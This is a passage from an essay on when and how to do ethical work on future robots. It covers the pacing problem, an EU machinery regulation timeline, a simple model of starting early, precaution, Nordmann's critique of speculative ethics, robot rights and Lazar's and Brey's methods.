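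Moor divided a technological revolution into three stages, which Brey (2012) also used. In the introduction stage, a few people use an expensive novelty. In the permeation stage it gets cheaper and spreads, and in the power stage it affects almost everyone. Moor expected ethical problems to multiply across these stages because the technology affects more people and they find unplanned uses for it. New abilities also create what he called policy vacuums, situations that no existing rule fits. John Weckert, who wrote with Moor on the ethics of nanotechnology, gives the example of computer programs, which at first did not fit easily into any model of intellectual property.

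Growing problems make a subject more important, but they don't by themselves make it urgent. If people could fill each policy vacuum as soon as it appeared, they would lose little by waiting for it. The better support for urgency in Moor's essay is his claim that the outcome is not inevitable, because people can choose which technologies to have and how to use them. Moor is rejecting technological determinism, the view that a technology's own properties settle its effects on society. Ethical work would be useless whenever it was done if determinism were true, but if Moor is right, it can help, and it helps most while the choices are still open.

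Moor recommended that ethicists work before, during and after a technology's development, rather than try to settle everything at the start. He wanted them to work alongside engineers and social scientists and give more specific guidance than abstract moral theories provide. Early predictions then don't have to be as accurate, because ethicists can correct them later, but somebody has to keep updating the early work.

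### The pacing problem

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the American legal scholar Gary Marchant gave another reason for starting early. He argued that technologies develop faster and faster, while legislatures are often gridlocked, regulations are slow to change and courts are slower still. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight. Writers on technology policy call this the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) adds that people quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, which widens the gap.

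The pacing problem and the control dilemma could each exist without the other, though they are easily confused. A parliament in 1908 that could pass any law in an afternoon would still not have known what to do about cars, and one with perfect foresight could still have acted too slowly.

The time lawmakers take is documented, at least for individual rules. For example, the EU's Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines sold in Europe, including industrial robots, and replaces a directive from 2006. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, gives the dates of the regulation's first draft and entry into force, and European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery* (2023) lists the steps in between.

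| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the regulation | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament adopts its negotiating position | 20 May 2022 | 13 |
| Council, which represents the member states, adopts its position | 24 June 2022 | 14 |
| Negotiators reach a deal | 15 December 2022 | 20 |
| Parliament and Council sign | 14 June 2023 | 26 |
| Regulation enters into force | 19 July 2023 | 27 |
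| Manufacturers must comply | 20 January 2027 | 69 |

The last date comes from EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, changed the date from the 14 January given in the original text.

The whole process takes five years and nine months. Legislators took 27 months of that, and the remaining three and a half years are a transition period in which companies and authorities prepare. If parliament had agreed to the proposal on the day it arrived, it would have saved only those 27 months, unless it had also shortened the transition.

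The requirements for AI in machines will take longer. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was going to impose strict duties on AI that performs safety functions in machinery. In July 2026, legislators removed machinery from that part of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The Commission must now write the requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*), more than seven years after that regulation was first proposed.

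The European Trade Union Confederation criticised this delay in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. It imagined a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because there is no record. Until the new requirements are in place, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but the unions object that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. The change was meant to spare manufacturers from meeting two overlapping sets of rules, but it also lengthened the lead time.

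One regulation is a small sample, and it may be a poor guide to how long other kinds of guidance take. The 69 months exclude the years of study before the Commission published its proposal. But a hospital can change its purchasing rules in weeks, and a manufacturer can adopt a code of conduct without legislation, though both are easier to ignore or abandon than a law.

How far a rule falls behind also depends on what it regulates. At 2025 growth rates, the number of factory robots in operation would grow by about 64% over 69 months, and annual sales of consumer robots would grow sixfold. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips would grow tenfold over the same period at its recent rate. Legislators working at the speed of the Machinery Regulation could keep up with factory robots reasonably well, but would have a much harder time with a household product that suddenly became popular.

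### A simple model of starting now or later

Whether to start now depends on the lead time and on when the robots will arrive, which nobody knows. *Exploring ethical approaches to evaluate future technology scenarios* (2005) included a simple model of how slowly social systems respond to technological change. An even simpler model is enough to compare starting now with waiting. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

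Let T be the number of years until some kind of robot is in wide use, and L the number of years it takes to prepare guidance about it. The guidance is ready in year L if work starts now, or in year L + d if people wait d years. Assume for the moment that guidance prevents harm worth V if it is ready by year T, and prevents none if it is late.

If the robots arrive before year L, the guidance is late even if work starts today. If they arrive after year L + d, it is in time even if work starts after the delay. Starting now makes a difference only if the robots arrive between those dates, so its net value is

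P(L ≤ T < L + d) · V − K

where K is the extra cost of starting now instead of later. K includes work wasted on machines that never appear or that turn out differently from what people expected.

This example assumes a lead time of eight years, which allows a couple of years of study before a legislative process like that of the Machinery Regulation, and a delay of five years. Starting now rather than in five years then matters only if the robots arrive between year 8 and year 13. The example also assumes that the arrival time, T, follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of T follows a bell curve with a spread of sigma. If the median arrival time is ten years and sigma is 0.6, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the robots arrive between 5.5 and 18 years from now. If the median is thirty years and sigma is 1.0, the same two-thirds range is 11 to 82 years.

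If V is 100, the results are as follows.

| Median arrival | Sigma | Chance of arrival in years 8–13 | Net value if K = 5 | Net value if K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.6 | 0.10 | +5 | −10 |
| 10 years | 0.6 | 0.31 | +26 | +11 |
| 30 years | 1.0 | 0.11 | +6 | −9 |

Starting now is worthwhile in all three cases if it costs 5. If it costs 20, it is worthwhile only when the median is ten years.

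For someone who expects the robots in thirty years, the date is still uncertain enough to leave an 11% chance that they arrive in the years when an early start would help. That chance alone makes a cheap study worth doing. With less uncertainty (a sigma of 0.6 instead of 1.0), the chance would fall to 7%, and if everyone knew that the robots would take exactly thirty years, starting now would gain nothing. So unless the work is expensive, a sceptic who wants to postpone it has to be confident that robots are far off, rather than just think it likely.

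Shortening the median arrival time from thirty years to ten nearly triples the value of an early start, before costs, but shortening it from ten to four cuts that value by two-thirds. With a four-year median, the robots have an 88% chance of arriving before the guidance even if work begins today. Writers who cite ever faster progress as a reason to start an eight-year project may therefore be weakening their case.

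Speeding up the guidance would help more in that situation. If the lead time were two years instead of eight, the chance that an early start makes the difference would rise from 10% to 70%. People who expect capable robots very soon should probably focus on purchasing rules, professional codes and temporary restrictions, and leave elaborate legislation for later.

That advice assumes that late guidance is worthless, which is often too harsh. Suppose instead that robots cause a steady amount of harm each year until guidance arrives and stops it. Waiting five years would then mean, on average, 4.7 more years of avoidable harm if the median is four years, 2.6 if it is ten and 0.7 if it is thirty. On this assumption, faster progress always makes starting now more valuable. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how entrenched the robots are when guidance arrives. Late rules will help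 if a hospital can still change how it uses its robots, but they will do much less if it has rebuilt its wards and let its staff go.

The model also gives a rough idea of how much errors in hardware forecasts matter. A 37-fold error in computing power after twenty years shifts the expected date by about seven years. If the median moves from ten years to seventeen and sigma stays the same, the chance of arrival in the critical years falls from 31% to 22%. Starting now would still be worth a cost of 20, but only barely.

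K may be the hardest quantity to estimate. Suppose there is only an even chance that people are studying the right kind of robot, and that if they are wrong, they find out after five years and start again. They would lose their early work but be no further behind than if they had waited. In the middle case, the gain from starting now falls from 31 to 16, which exceeds a cost of 5 but not one of 20. Brey observes that foresight is more reliable over one to five years than over thirty. This is a problem for guidance with an eight-year lead time, which has to concern robots at least eight years away. Some critics, including Horner, doubt that anyone can fill policy vacuums by anticipating them, while Seth Lazar, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, defends anticipation within a limited horizon.

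### Acting without reliable probabilities

Collingridge would have rejected the probabilities in the model. He thought that people deciding about a new technology act under ignorance, meaning they can't list what might happen, let alone say how likely it is. Several rules are meant to guide people in that position.

The most familiar is the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a moderate version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying affordable measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions would stop a new technology until its makers show that it is safe. Moor and Weckert included the principle among the things to consider in the early stages of nanotechnology.

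The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong precautionary principle gives no direction, because precautions have dangers too. A ban on robots that lift patients might protect patients from being dropped, but it might also leave them in bed because there are too few nurses, or leave the nurses with injured backs. A requirement to avoid every serious risk would therefore rule out both allowing the robots and banning them.

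Defenders can reply that the Rio version only rules out one excuse for doing nothing. It does not demand a ban, and it leaves people to compare the dangers of acting with those of waiting. This answers Sunstein's objection but makes the principle much less decisive, because someone still has to judge which threats are serious and which measures are affordable. The principle still fits the case for early ethical study quite well, since a study costs little and does not keep robots from patients.

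The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a more pessimistic rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German, 1984 in English). He argued that when the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to the bad prognosis than to the good one. He reasoned that evolution proceeds by small steps and can tolerate many mistakes, whereas modern technology advances in enormous steps and soon becomes hard to reverse. He also thought that people may gamble with what is theirs, but have no right to risk the existence of humanity, or what makes life human, in the hope of improvement.

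Somebody can imagine a disaster for almost any invention. If the worst prediction always took priority, whoever imagined the worst disaster would decide policy, and the benefits of robots for disabled or lonely people would hardly count. Jonas had a partial answer, since he meant the rule only for dangers on the scale of humanity's survival. That limit keeps the rule from blocking every new machine, but it also excludes most questions in robot ethics, such as who pays when a delivery robot knocks someone down. The rule might apply to fleets of autonomous weapons.

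Jonas's rule requires less of people at an early stage than it may seem to. For him, the first duty of an ethics of the future was to form an idea of technology's distant effects, which is a reason to study them but not yet to forbid anything. He also pointed out that people issue warnings to prevent what they predict. It would be unfair to mock them if the disaster did not happen, since the warning may have prevented it.

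In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the development could never be undone and more information was on its way. They showed that waiting has value because it keeps both choices open until people know more. A project can therefore be worth postponing even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. The same reasoning seems to favour delaying work on robot ethics until it is clearer which robots are coming, to avoid spending money on studying the wrong ones.

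The main objection to waiting is Collingridge's dilemma. Much of the important information about robots will come only from using them, and by then they will be hard to change. Manufacturers also need not wait just because ethicists do. A supporter of waiting can answer that some information arrives earlier, from prototypes, trials and orders. Because waiting until the future is clear could go on for ever, a sensible plan would specify what to wait for, such as the first hospital trial of a lifting robot.

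Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting also depends on how hard a decision is to undo. People can abandon an ethical study at any time and lose only what they have spent on it, but a care home may not be able to rehire the staff it replaced with robots. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to delay a large purchase of robots than to delay studying their ethics, and it may even support an early study to identify what information is worth waiting for.

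### Keeping robots easy to change

Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to make decisions that are easy to correct; he did not think better forecasting would solve it. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can fix it quickly and cheaply. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and avoiding high fixed costs. Genus and Stirling report that his warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, the American space shuttle, large irrigation schemes and prefabricated tower blocks.

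Many robots look promising by those signs because they are small units and a manufacturer can often change their behaviour with new software. A care home could rent two lifting robots for a year, keep its hoists and staff, and record every failure. It could return the robots if they frightened the residents. A home that rebuilt its bathrooms to suit one company's machine would lose most of that freedom, even with the same robot.

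Early ethical work is also less urgent if people can easily change the robots already in use. Suppose that late guidance could still prevent half the harm. Starting now would then gain only half as much. In the case with a median of ten years, the gain would fall from 31 to 16, so an early start would no longer be worth a cost of 20. If late guidance could prevent all of the harm, starting now would gain nothing and the question would not be urgent.

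But flexibility costs money, and Croy doubted that anyone could tell early on how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody knew that cars would pollute the air, so nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor the pollution. He also thought the advice to keep options open was too vague, since every decision closes some options and opens others, and the aim should be to keep the desirable ones. Identifying those requires some of the foresight that Collingridge had declared impossible. An inflexible approach is also sometimes reasonable, as in an urgent search for a cure, when delay may do more harm than mistakes.

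Croy's own, more modest proposal was that when people know very little, they should pursue a variety of designs, make sure that at least some are easy to correct, and then narrow the choice as their predictions improve. For robots, that might mean a health service trying simple powered hoists alongside humanoid carers without committing to either.

Some harms cannot be corrected after they happen. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, de Jong (2025) gives the example of large quantum computers, which could break the encryption that protects today's communications, however adaptable the computers' design. A robot weapon that kills a civilian is a clearer case, because a later software update can only protect other people. De Jong, who would match the ethical method to a technology's maturity, also observes that designers need some idea of the likely problems before they can make a machine adaptable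 to them. She adds that, in practice, flexibility often amounts to little more than periodic evaluation.

The forklift in the unions' example illustrates her point about foresight. If its designers had made it record what the sensors detected and why the brake stayed off, the company could have found and corrected the fault. Someone had to plan for this before the forklift went on sale, because an investigation cannot recover data that the machine never stored. So even a policy of correcting mistakes as they appear requires early answers to a few questions, such as what a robot must record, who may see the records and who can order it to stop.

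Those last two questions concern power as much as engineering, and Collingridge had less to offer on them. Genus and Stirling note that he wanted to include people who are usually left out of decisions about technology, but did not explain how to identify them or how to give them influence over more powerful interests. A care home's owner, staff and residents may disagree about whether a robot was a mistake. If only the owner can cancel the contract, the robot may stay for years against the residents' wishes, even if it is easy to return.

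## The dispute over ethics for machines that do not exist

Deciding before a forklift goes on sale what it must record is ethical work on a machine that does not exist yet but closely resembles machines already in use. Premise 5 of the trend argument makes the much stronger claim that ethical work on future robots is good enough to help even though nobody knows which robots will come. The main objections to this kind of work come from a dispute in the 2000s about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules. Critics called much of the ethics of nanotechnology "speculative ethics" because it treated imagined technologies as if they were already on their way.

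### Nordmann's "if and then"

The best-known criticism is *If and Then* (2007), by Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt. It concerns human enhancement, the hope that nanotechnology and related sciences will give people much longer lives, new senses or faster minds. Nordmann objected to a four-step pattern of reasoning, but not to debates about cosmetic surgery or Viagra, which already existed.

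1. Somebody supposes that a certain technology becomes possible.
2. They observe that it would then raise a serious moral question.
3. They stop treating the technology as a supposition and start treating it as something that is coming.
4. They conclude that people must deal with the moral question now.

Nordmann accepted the first two steps. If people could conquer ageing, he wrote, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He rejected the third step, which turns this into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Another of his examples was the proposal to change criminal law so that it can hold machines responsible, in case they come to act increasingly independently.

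The same steps lead to the claim that "if robots become as capable as nurses, then we must decide now whether they may replace them". Hospitals would face that decision if robots were as capable as nurses, but without a reason to expect such robots within any particular period, it doesn't follow that they must decide now. A hospital board that accepted the claim might spend its meetings on robot nurses and never discuss the cameras and sensors it already uses to monitor patients remotely.

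Nordmann thought that growth charts often helped people to forget the "if". He quoted the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients had managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, four years later. At "a similar rate of progress", according to the minutes, they might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann suspected that the workshop was relying on Moore's law without saying so, and the figures are consistent with his suspicion. The patients' speed had doubled every 11 months. If speech runs at about 750 letters a minute, they would have matched it by around 2013 at that rate. The date of 2020 fits a doubling time of two years, the usual figure for Moore's law.

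Nordmann also believed that no existing trend led from these devices to speech, because nobody knew how to find a thought in the brain. But in 2023 a team at Stanford reported that implants allowed a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly to produce 62 words a minute, about 40% of the speed of conversation. The implants picked up the brain signals for the mouth movements she was attempting, so the team did not have to find her thoughts. The forecast was too early, but Nordmann had also misjudged what the engineers would need to know. A sceptic about robots could make the same mistake by assuming that a robot must do a nurse's work the way a nurse does.

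People can also stop treating a technology as hypothetical by requiring doubters to prove that it will not arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that assuming artificial intelligence was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann accused him of inferring equal probabilities from a lack of certainty. But Bostrom's conclusion did not require equal probabilities, since a possibility can be worth considering even at odds of ten to one against.

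Nordmann contrasted this with global warming, where the public and politicians had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real. Defenders of early robot ethics can accept that standard. They might argue that robots have a fair chance of doing much of a nurse's lifting within ten years, and that rules take about eight years to prepare, so work on them should start now. This argument states a probability, whereas the third step in Nordmann's account falsely implies certainty.

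### Roache's reply

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, answered Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientific progress would lack ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would be impossible. She called speculation a red herring and argued that ethicists should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, whether it concerns the present or a distant possibility.

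Roache pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can recommend preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. For example, a 1% chance of 1,000 units of harm has an expected harm of 10 units, twice that of a certain harm of 5 units. A rule that ethicists must always address the likelier problem first would put the smaller expected harm first in this case.

Roache's principle is sound, but it is hard to apply to technologies about which little is known. An ethicist would have to estimate how likely the machine is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm early study could prevent. Without evidence for these estimates, the answer depends on whatever numbers the ethicist chooses. Roache shows that speculative work can be worth doing, but a research council couldn't use her reply to decide whether to fund a study of robot nurses.

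### What an imaginary machine can teach

The philosopher Armin Grunwald took a position between these two. He argued that ethical judgements about technology depend on knowledge of its consequences, which is always somewhat uncertain. He accepted speculation about future technologies if people make clear what they know and what they are guessing, but he denied that it could ever be applied ethics, which aims to guide particular decisions. He called it explorative philosophy, a study of what people's visions mean, how they understand human beings and how much anyone can know about the future.

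On this view, a seminar about a robot that loves its owner may teach its members something about love, but they should not use it to advise the government on robot safety. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School similarly argued that abstract examples of idealised technologies can produce only theoretical knowledge, not practical recommendations.

*The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics* (Rueda, 2023) describes a typical example of the theoretical kind. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a "God Machine", a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts in 2050 and intervenes only to prevent gravely immoral acts. They used it to argue that losing the freedom to do terrible things would matter little if the benefits were large enough. Their argument does not depend on whether anyone could build the machine.

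Another of Rueda's examples suggests that the line between theory and practice is less strict. He once imagined a cheap and perfectly safe pill that made people far more moral, and argued that even this pill would be very hard to use against climate change because so many people would have to take it. This is practical advice about real drugs, because if the best imaginable version of a technology wouldn't solve a problem, a worse version probably won't either.

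The same method works for robots. Suppose a robot minder never drops a child, never breaks down and always calls for help in time. If ten hours a day alone with this machine would still harm the child, making real robot minders safer will not remove that harm, and a safety certificate should not reassure parents about it. Imagining a perfect robot helps because it sets aside the question of accidents. But only studies of children can show whether ten hours would in fact be harmful.

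Diane Michelfelder argued in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, mainly with examples from computing, that speculation can also raise questions people would otherwise miss. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warned that judging all bioethics by its practical impact might wrongly restrict speculative work. Both are reasonable defences of philosophers' freedom to explore, but neither shows that the work is urgent.

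### Nordmann's case against anticipating the future

Nordmann later extended his criticism from wild speculation to the more careful work of governments and researchers who tried to anticipate the effects of new technologies. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he distinguished two ways of thinking about the future. Firefighters who practise for a plane crash at a nuclear power station are preparing for something that could happen in the world as it is. Nordmann called this future "trivial", meaning only that it is a later moment in a familiar world. A "non-trivial" future is a different world, in which new technologies have changed how people live and what they care about.

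He thought that anticipating a non-trivial future was incoherent. Its inhabitants would judge their machines by values formed while living with them, and nobody today can know those values. Judging the machines on their behalf would be paternalistic. He also objected that anticipation makes history look controllable, and that it encourages technological determinism by treating the future as already contained in today's research. He argued that people who think this way believe they can only prepare for what is coming.

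The distinction is easy to apply to some robots. A delivery robot that knocks down a pedestrian belongs to the familiar world, and a city can plan for it as it plans for bicycles. A society in which robots have raised most adults is a non-trivial future, and it would be foolish to write its family law today. But many important cases lie between these. A hospital that introduces lifting robots is still familiar in the first year, but after twenty years its nurses may have a different idea of what nursing is. Nordmann's distinction doesn't determine when planning for that hospital becomes incoherent.

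The charge of paternalism also applies to doing nothing. If a hospital removes its hoists and stops training staff to lift, it limits the choices of later nurses and patients, whether or not anyone considered those people. By planning ahead, people can keep those choices open and so respect the values of later nurses and patients, even if nobody can predict what those values will be.

In 2021 the philosopher Sergio Urueña replied that Nordmann had defined anticipation too narrowly, as an attempt to know what will happen. He distinguished four ways of using ideas about the future, which the example of robot nurses can illustrate.

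| Approach | What someone might ask about robot nurses |
|---|---|
| Predictive | How many will hospitals own in 2040? |
| Strategic | What must we do to have them, or to avoid them, by 2040? |
| Exploratory | What different ways of organising care might include them? |
| Critical-hermeneutic | Who is promoting the idea of robot nurses, and what does it assume about nursing? |

Nordmann's objections apply best to the predictive approach. Urueña thought that strategic planning could also make a chosen future look fixed, and that exploration could too if people left its assumptions unexamined. The critical-hermeneutic approach is the safest because it treats visions of the future as evidence about the present. It is also close to what Nordmann recommended, which was that ethicists examine the promises behind current research. He also allowed them to imagine other worlds as proposals that people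 could accept or reject.

Much of this disagreement is therefore about what "anticipation" means. But Urueña's safest approach is the least helpful to someone who has to write a rule. Studying the assumptions in an advertisement for robot nurses may show that its makers think of nursing as a series of physical tasks, but it won't show how often the robots will drop patients or whether hospitals will keep enough staff to step in when that happens.

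### Hype and scarce attention

Even sound ethical work on future machines could be wrong to do, or at least wrong to do first. One moral objection is that it gives sellers free publicity. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, observed that when philosophers discuss the ethics of nanotechnology, they make its promised powers more credible. Its most visionary promoters were therefore the first to call for ethical debate. A company that wants investors to believe in robot nurses might likewise welcome ethicists' concerns about them.

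Hostile critics can also help sellers by accepting their claims about what a technology can do and disputing only whether it is good. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype". In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar gives the example of writers who feared that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets. They trusted the advertising sellers over research that found modest effects, if any. An article warning that humanoids will soon replace all hospital nurses would likewise repeat the manufacturers' most optimistic forecast.

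Lazar replies that conditional claims about what would follow from a capability cannot plausibly add to hype. This seems too confident. People rarely discuss at length what they would do if something happened unless they think it might happen, so a listener who hears many debates about robot nurses may conclude that they are nearly here. Ethicists can reduce this effect by saying what engineers would have to achieve first. For a robot nurse, that includes durable hands and a sense of touch that no robot yet has.

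The other moral objection concerns opportunity cost, the value of whatever people could have done instead. James Moor, Patrick Lin and their co-editors had suggested in a 2007 book on nanoethics that raising irrelevant concerns does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignored the other questions ethicists could be studying. Philosophers were debating devices that would read minds while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, a real treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter a patient's mood and even personality.

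There is some evidence that fashion influences what ethicists study. According to Rueda, one analysis found that human enhancement had grown faster than any other subject in bioethics and the philosophy of medicine in recent decades. Growth in published papers is a poor measure of a subject's moral importance, though it doesn't prove that the attention was excessive.

Lazar rejects the idea that attention to the future must come at the expense of the present, and says that whether one cause harms another is an empirical question. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments on this question with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI did not make participants less worried about its present harms. But the experiments measured public concern, and research time is harder to share, since a grant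 for three years' work on robot nurses can't also pay for three years' work on patient monitoring. The objection is therefore stronger against funding decisions than against public debate, and it depends on what the money would otherwise have paid for.

### The dispute over robot rights

Robot rights provoke the opportunity-cost objection more often than most subjects in robot ethics. In their 2020 paper *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk argued that the subject distracted people from biased software, lost privacy and the exploitation of workers. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale joined them in writing a longer attack, *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*.

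"Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally" argues that robots are not the kind of thing that can have rights. On its account, people are living beings with bodies and needs, for whom things can go well or badly, while robots are tools that people use in dealing with one another. Its ethical argument is that machines already harm the people with least power, so the debate should be about limits on machines. In law, it sees the closest comparison in the rights of corporations, which have often helped powerful companies against workers, consumers and voters. Rights for robots could similarly protect the firms that own them.

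David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, is the best-known defender of taking robot rights seriously. In *Robot Rights* (2018), he separated the question of whether robots can have rights from whether they should. Many philosophers would first check whether a robot is conscious or can suffer. Gunkel objects that nobody can directly observe these properties in another being, and that in practice people often decide how to treat others based on their relationships with them. He also points out that rights come in many kinds. A company can own property without a right to vote, so a legal right for a robot need not resemble a human right.

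Both sides have a point, partly because they are often discussing different robots. The claim that a conscious robot would deserve protection concerns a machine that nobody knows how to build, and nothing in the robotics of 2026 indicates when one might exist. Birhane and her colleagues are right that this claim should not displace work on the harm machines do to people today. For example, a humanoid operated in a family's home by a remote worker raises immediate questions about the worker's pay and the family's privacy.

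The legal question is less remote. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the idea, and the Commission did not adopt it. If a robot were legally responsible for an injury but owned nothing, the victim might get no money while the manufacturer escaped blame. Supporters could reply that compulsory insurance, which Parliament also proposed, would pay the victim.

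This argument about liability is ethical work on something that does not exist, a law giving robots legal personality. Birhane and her colleagues used conditional reasoning to warn how companies would exploit such a law, and their warning was useful because legislators were already considering the proposal. Their metaphysical argument also applies to future machines, so they cannot consistently dismiss all discussion of them as a waste of time. Their better objection is that the subject gets too much priority, which is a much stronger objection to discussing conscious robots than to discussing legal personality for robots.

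### Lazar's conditions

Lazar tries to keep the useful kind of anticipation and avoid the rest. He was writing about AI, most of which is software, and gave four conditions that make anticipatory ethics especially appropriate:

1. The technology is improving rapidly.
2. The gap between a research discovery and its use throughout society could be small.
3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
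4. There are ways to influence those outcomes in advance.

He also limits how far ahead ethicists should usually look. His "technological horizon" includes the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about current systems and institutions. Within that horizon, ethicists should ask what dangers and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of current systems entered a society roughly like today's.

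This method is meant to avoid technological determinism, which Lazar considers the most compelling objection to anticipatory ethics. A determinist might say that robot minders will destroy family life. Someone using Lazar's method would instead identify a feature of the robot, such as its ability to keep a child safe without an adult, and a feature of society, such as long working hours. Together these make parents more likely to leave children alone with robots, but an employer or a government could change the outcome by changing the hours.

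Robots meet the first condition unevenly, since their computers have improved much faster than their hands and sense of touch. Whether they meet the third depends on the job. A robot weapon could spare civilians or kill many of them, whereas a poor parcel sorter usually does nothing worse than damage a parcel.

The second condition is the hardest for robots to meet. Lazar argues that companies can deliver new AI to billions of people with a software update, because the computers are already in place. In 2010, Facebook needed only months to apply conference research on predicting clicks to 700 million users. He admits that the point is contentious even for software, since Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that research often takes a long time to become useful products.

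Robots have to be manufactured, so a software update can't put them in new homes. Bank of America forecasts production of 1.2 million humanoids a year by 2030. At that rate, even if every robot went to an American home, it would take about eleven years to supply one household in ten. Production would probably keep growing, which would shorten that time, but regulators could see the factories being built.

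The gap can be short for robots that people already own, because many of them can receive new software. An update could let a robot vacuum cleaner recognise the people it films, or let a drone choose its own targets. Lazar's second condition therefore holds much better for new uses of existing robots than for household humanoids. Ethicists have a reason to study what updates could do to machines already in homes and armies, even if those machines look less impressive.

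Robots meet the fourth condition comparatively well. Lazar thinks ethicists have little direct influence over medicine or nanotechnology but can help shape the design of AI systems. Robot designers can also build in record-keeping, speed limits and a stop button, and hospitals can refuse to buy robots without them. Because robots are physical products, inspectors can test them and authorities can order a recall.

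The horizon is harder to locate than the conditions suggest. A robot that lifts patients under supervision is a plausible extension of current machines, but experts disagree about whether a robot that could do everything a nurse does is one too. Lazar suspects that even AI capable of transforming every sector of society is within the horizon, because he expects it to resemble today's systems. He accepts that others may reasonably disagree. Ethicists who adopt his limit therefore still need forecasts to judge which extensions are plausible.

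Institutions also change during the ethical work. Anyone who studied AI safety in European machinery in 2024 would have assumed that the AI Act's strict duties would apply, and would have had to rewrite part of the analysis when legislators changed the Act two years later. If work with a lead time of eight years or more makes the simplifying assumption that institutions stay fixed, somebody has to keep checking that assumption.

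### Predictions and conditional claims

Nordmann's "if and then" argument defeats the unconditional claim that robot nurses are coming and that people must therefore settle the ethics of using them now. The objection from determinism defeats the prediction that robot nurses will ruin or rescue health care whatever hospitals and governments do. Neither defeats the conditional claim that a hospital will struggle to reverse its decision if it buys lifting robots and dismisses the staff who did the lifting. That claim can be true even if no hospital ever does this, and people can test it against what happened when hospitals adopted other machines.

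The opportunity-cost objection also applies to conditional claims, because most of the countless true ones are not worth studying. Choosing among them requires estimating how likely the "if" is and how much early work would help, so uncertainty about when robots will arrive affects which questions ethicists should choose, even if the answers don't depend on it. Conditional work can also feed hype if ethicists keep choosing the scenarios that companies advertise. Nordmann's point about changing values matters more for more distant scenarios, because an ethicist may describe the consequences of a robot correctly and still misjudge how the people living with it would feel about them.

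## Methods for anticipating the ethics of robots

Ethicists who make conditional claims about future robots need a way to decide which conditions to consider. Philosophers have proposed many methods, and an invented example can show how they differ. In the example, a company is about to sell a humanoid household robot. The robot has cameras in its head and two arms that can lift a 10-kilogram laundry basket. When it gets stuck, a company employee controls it remotely and watches through its cameras. A woman is thinking of buying one for her father, who has dementia and lives alone.

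Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente, distinguishes two ways of dealing with uncertainty about a new technology. The generic approach is to consider only features that nearly every version of the technology will have. The developers of nuclear power, for instance, knew early on that any reactor would leave radioactive waste. The forecasting approach is to predict particular products and uses. This can reveal many more problems, but some will never arise because the forecasts are wrong. Brey's own method, anticipatory technology ethics, combines the two approaches but emphasizes forecasting.

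### Brey's three levels

The method starts with the techniques themselves, which make up the technology level. It then covers the products engineers build from them, which Brey calls artifacts, and finally the ways people use those products, which he calls applications.

At the technology level, the home robot combines navigation by camera with powered arms. The camera captures images of everyone in the house, including visitors who never agreed to it. To hold up a 10-kilogram basket, the robot's arms must exert about 100 newtons of force, and they could press about as hard on somebody's hand. Engineers can program the arms to use less force near people, but then the robot has to detect them. Brey thinks engineers can tell ethicists what they need to know at this level, without a separate study of the future.

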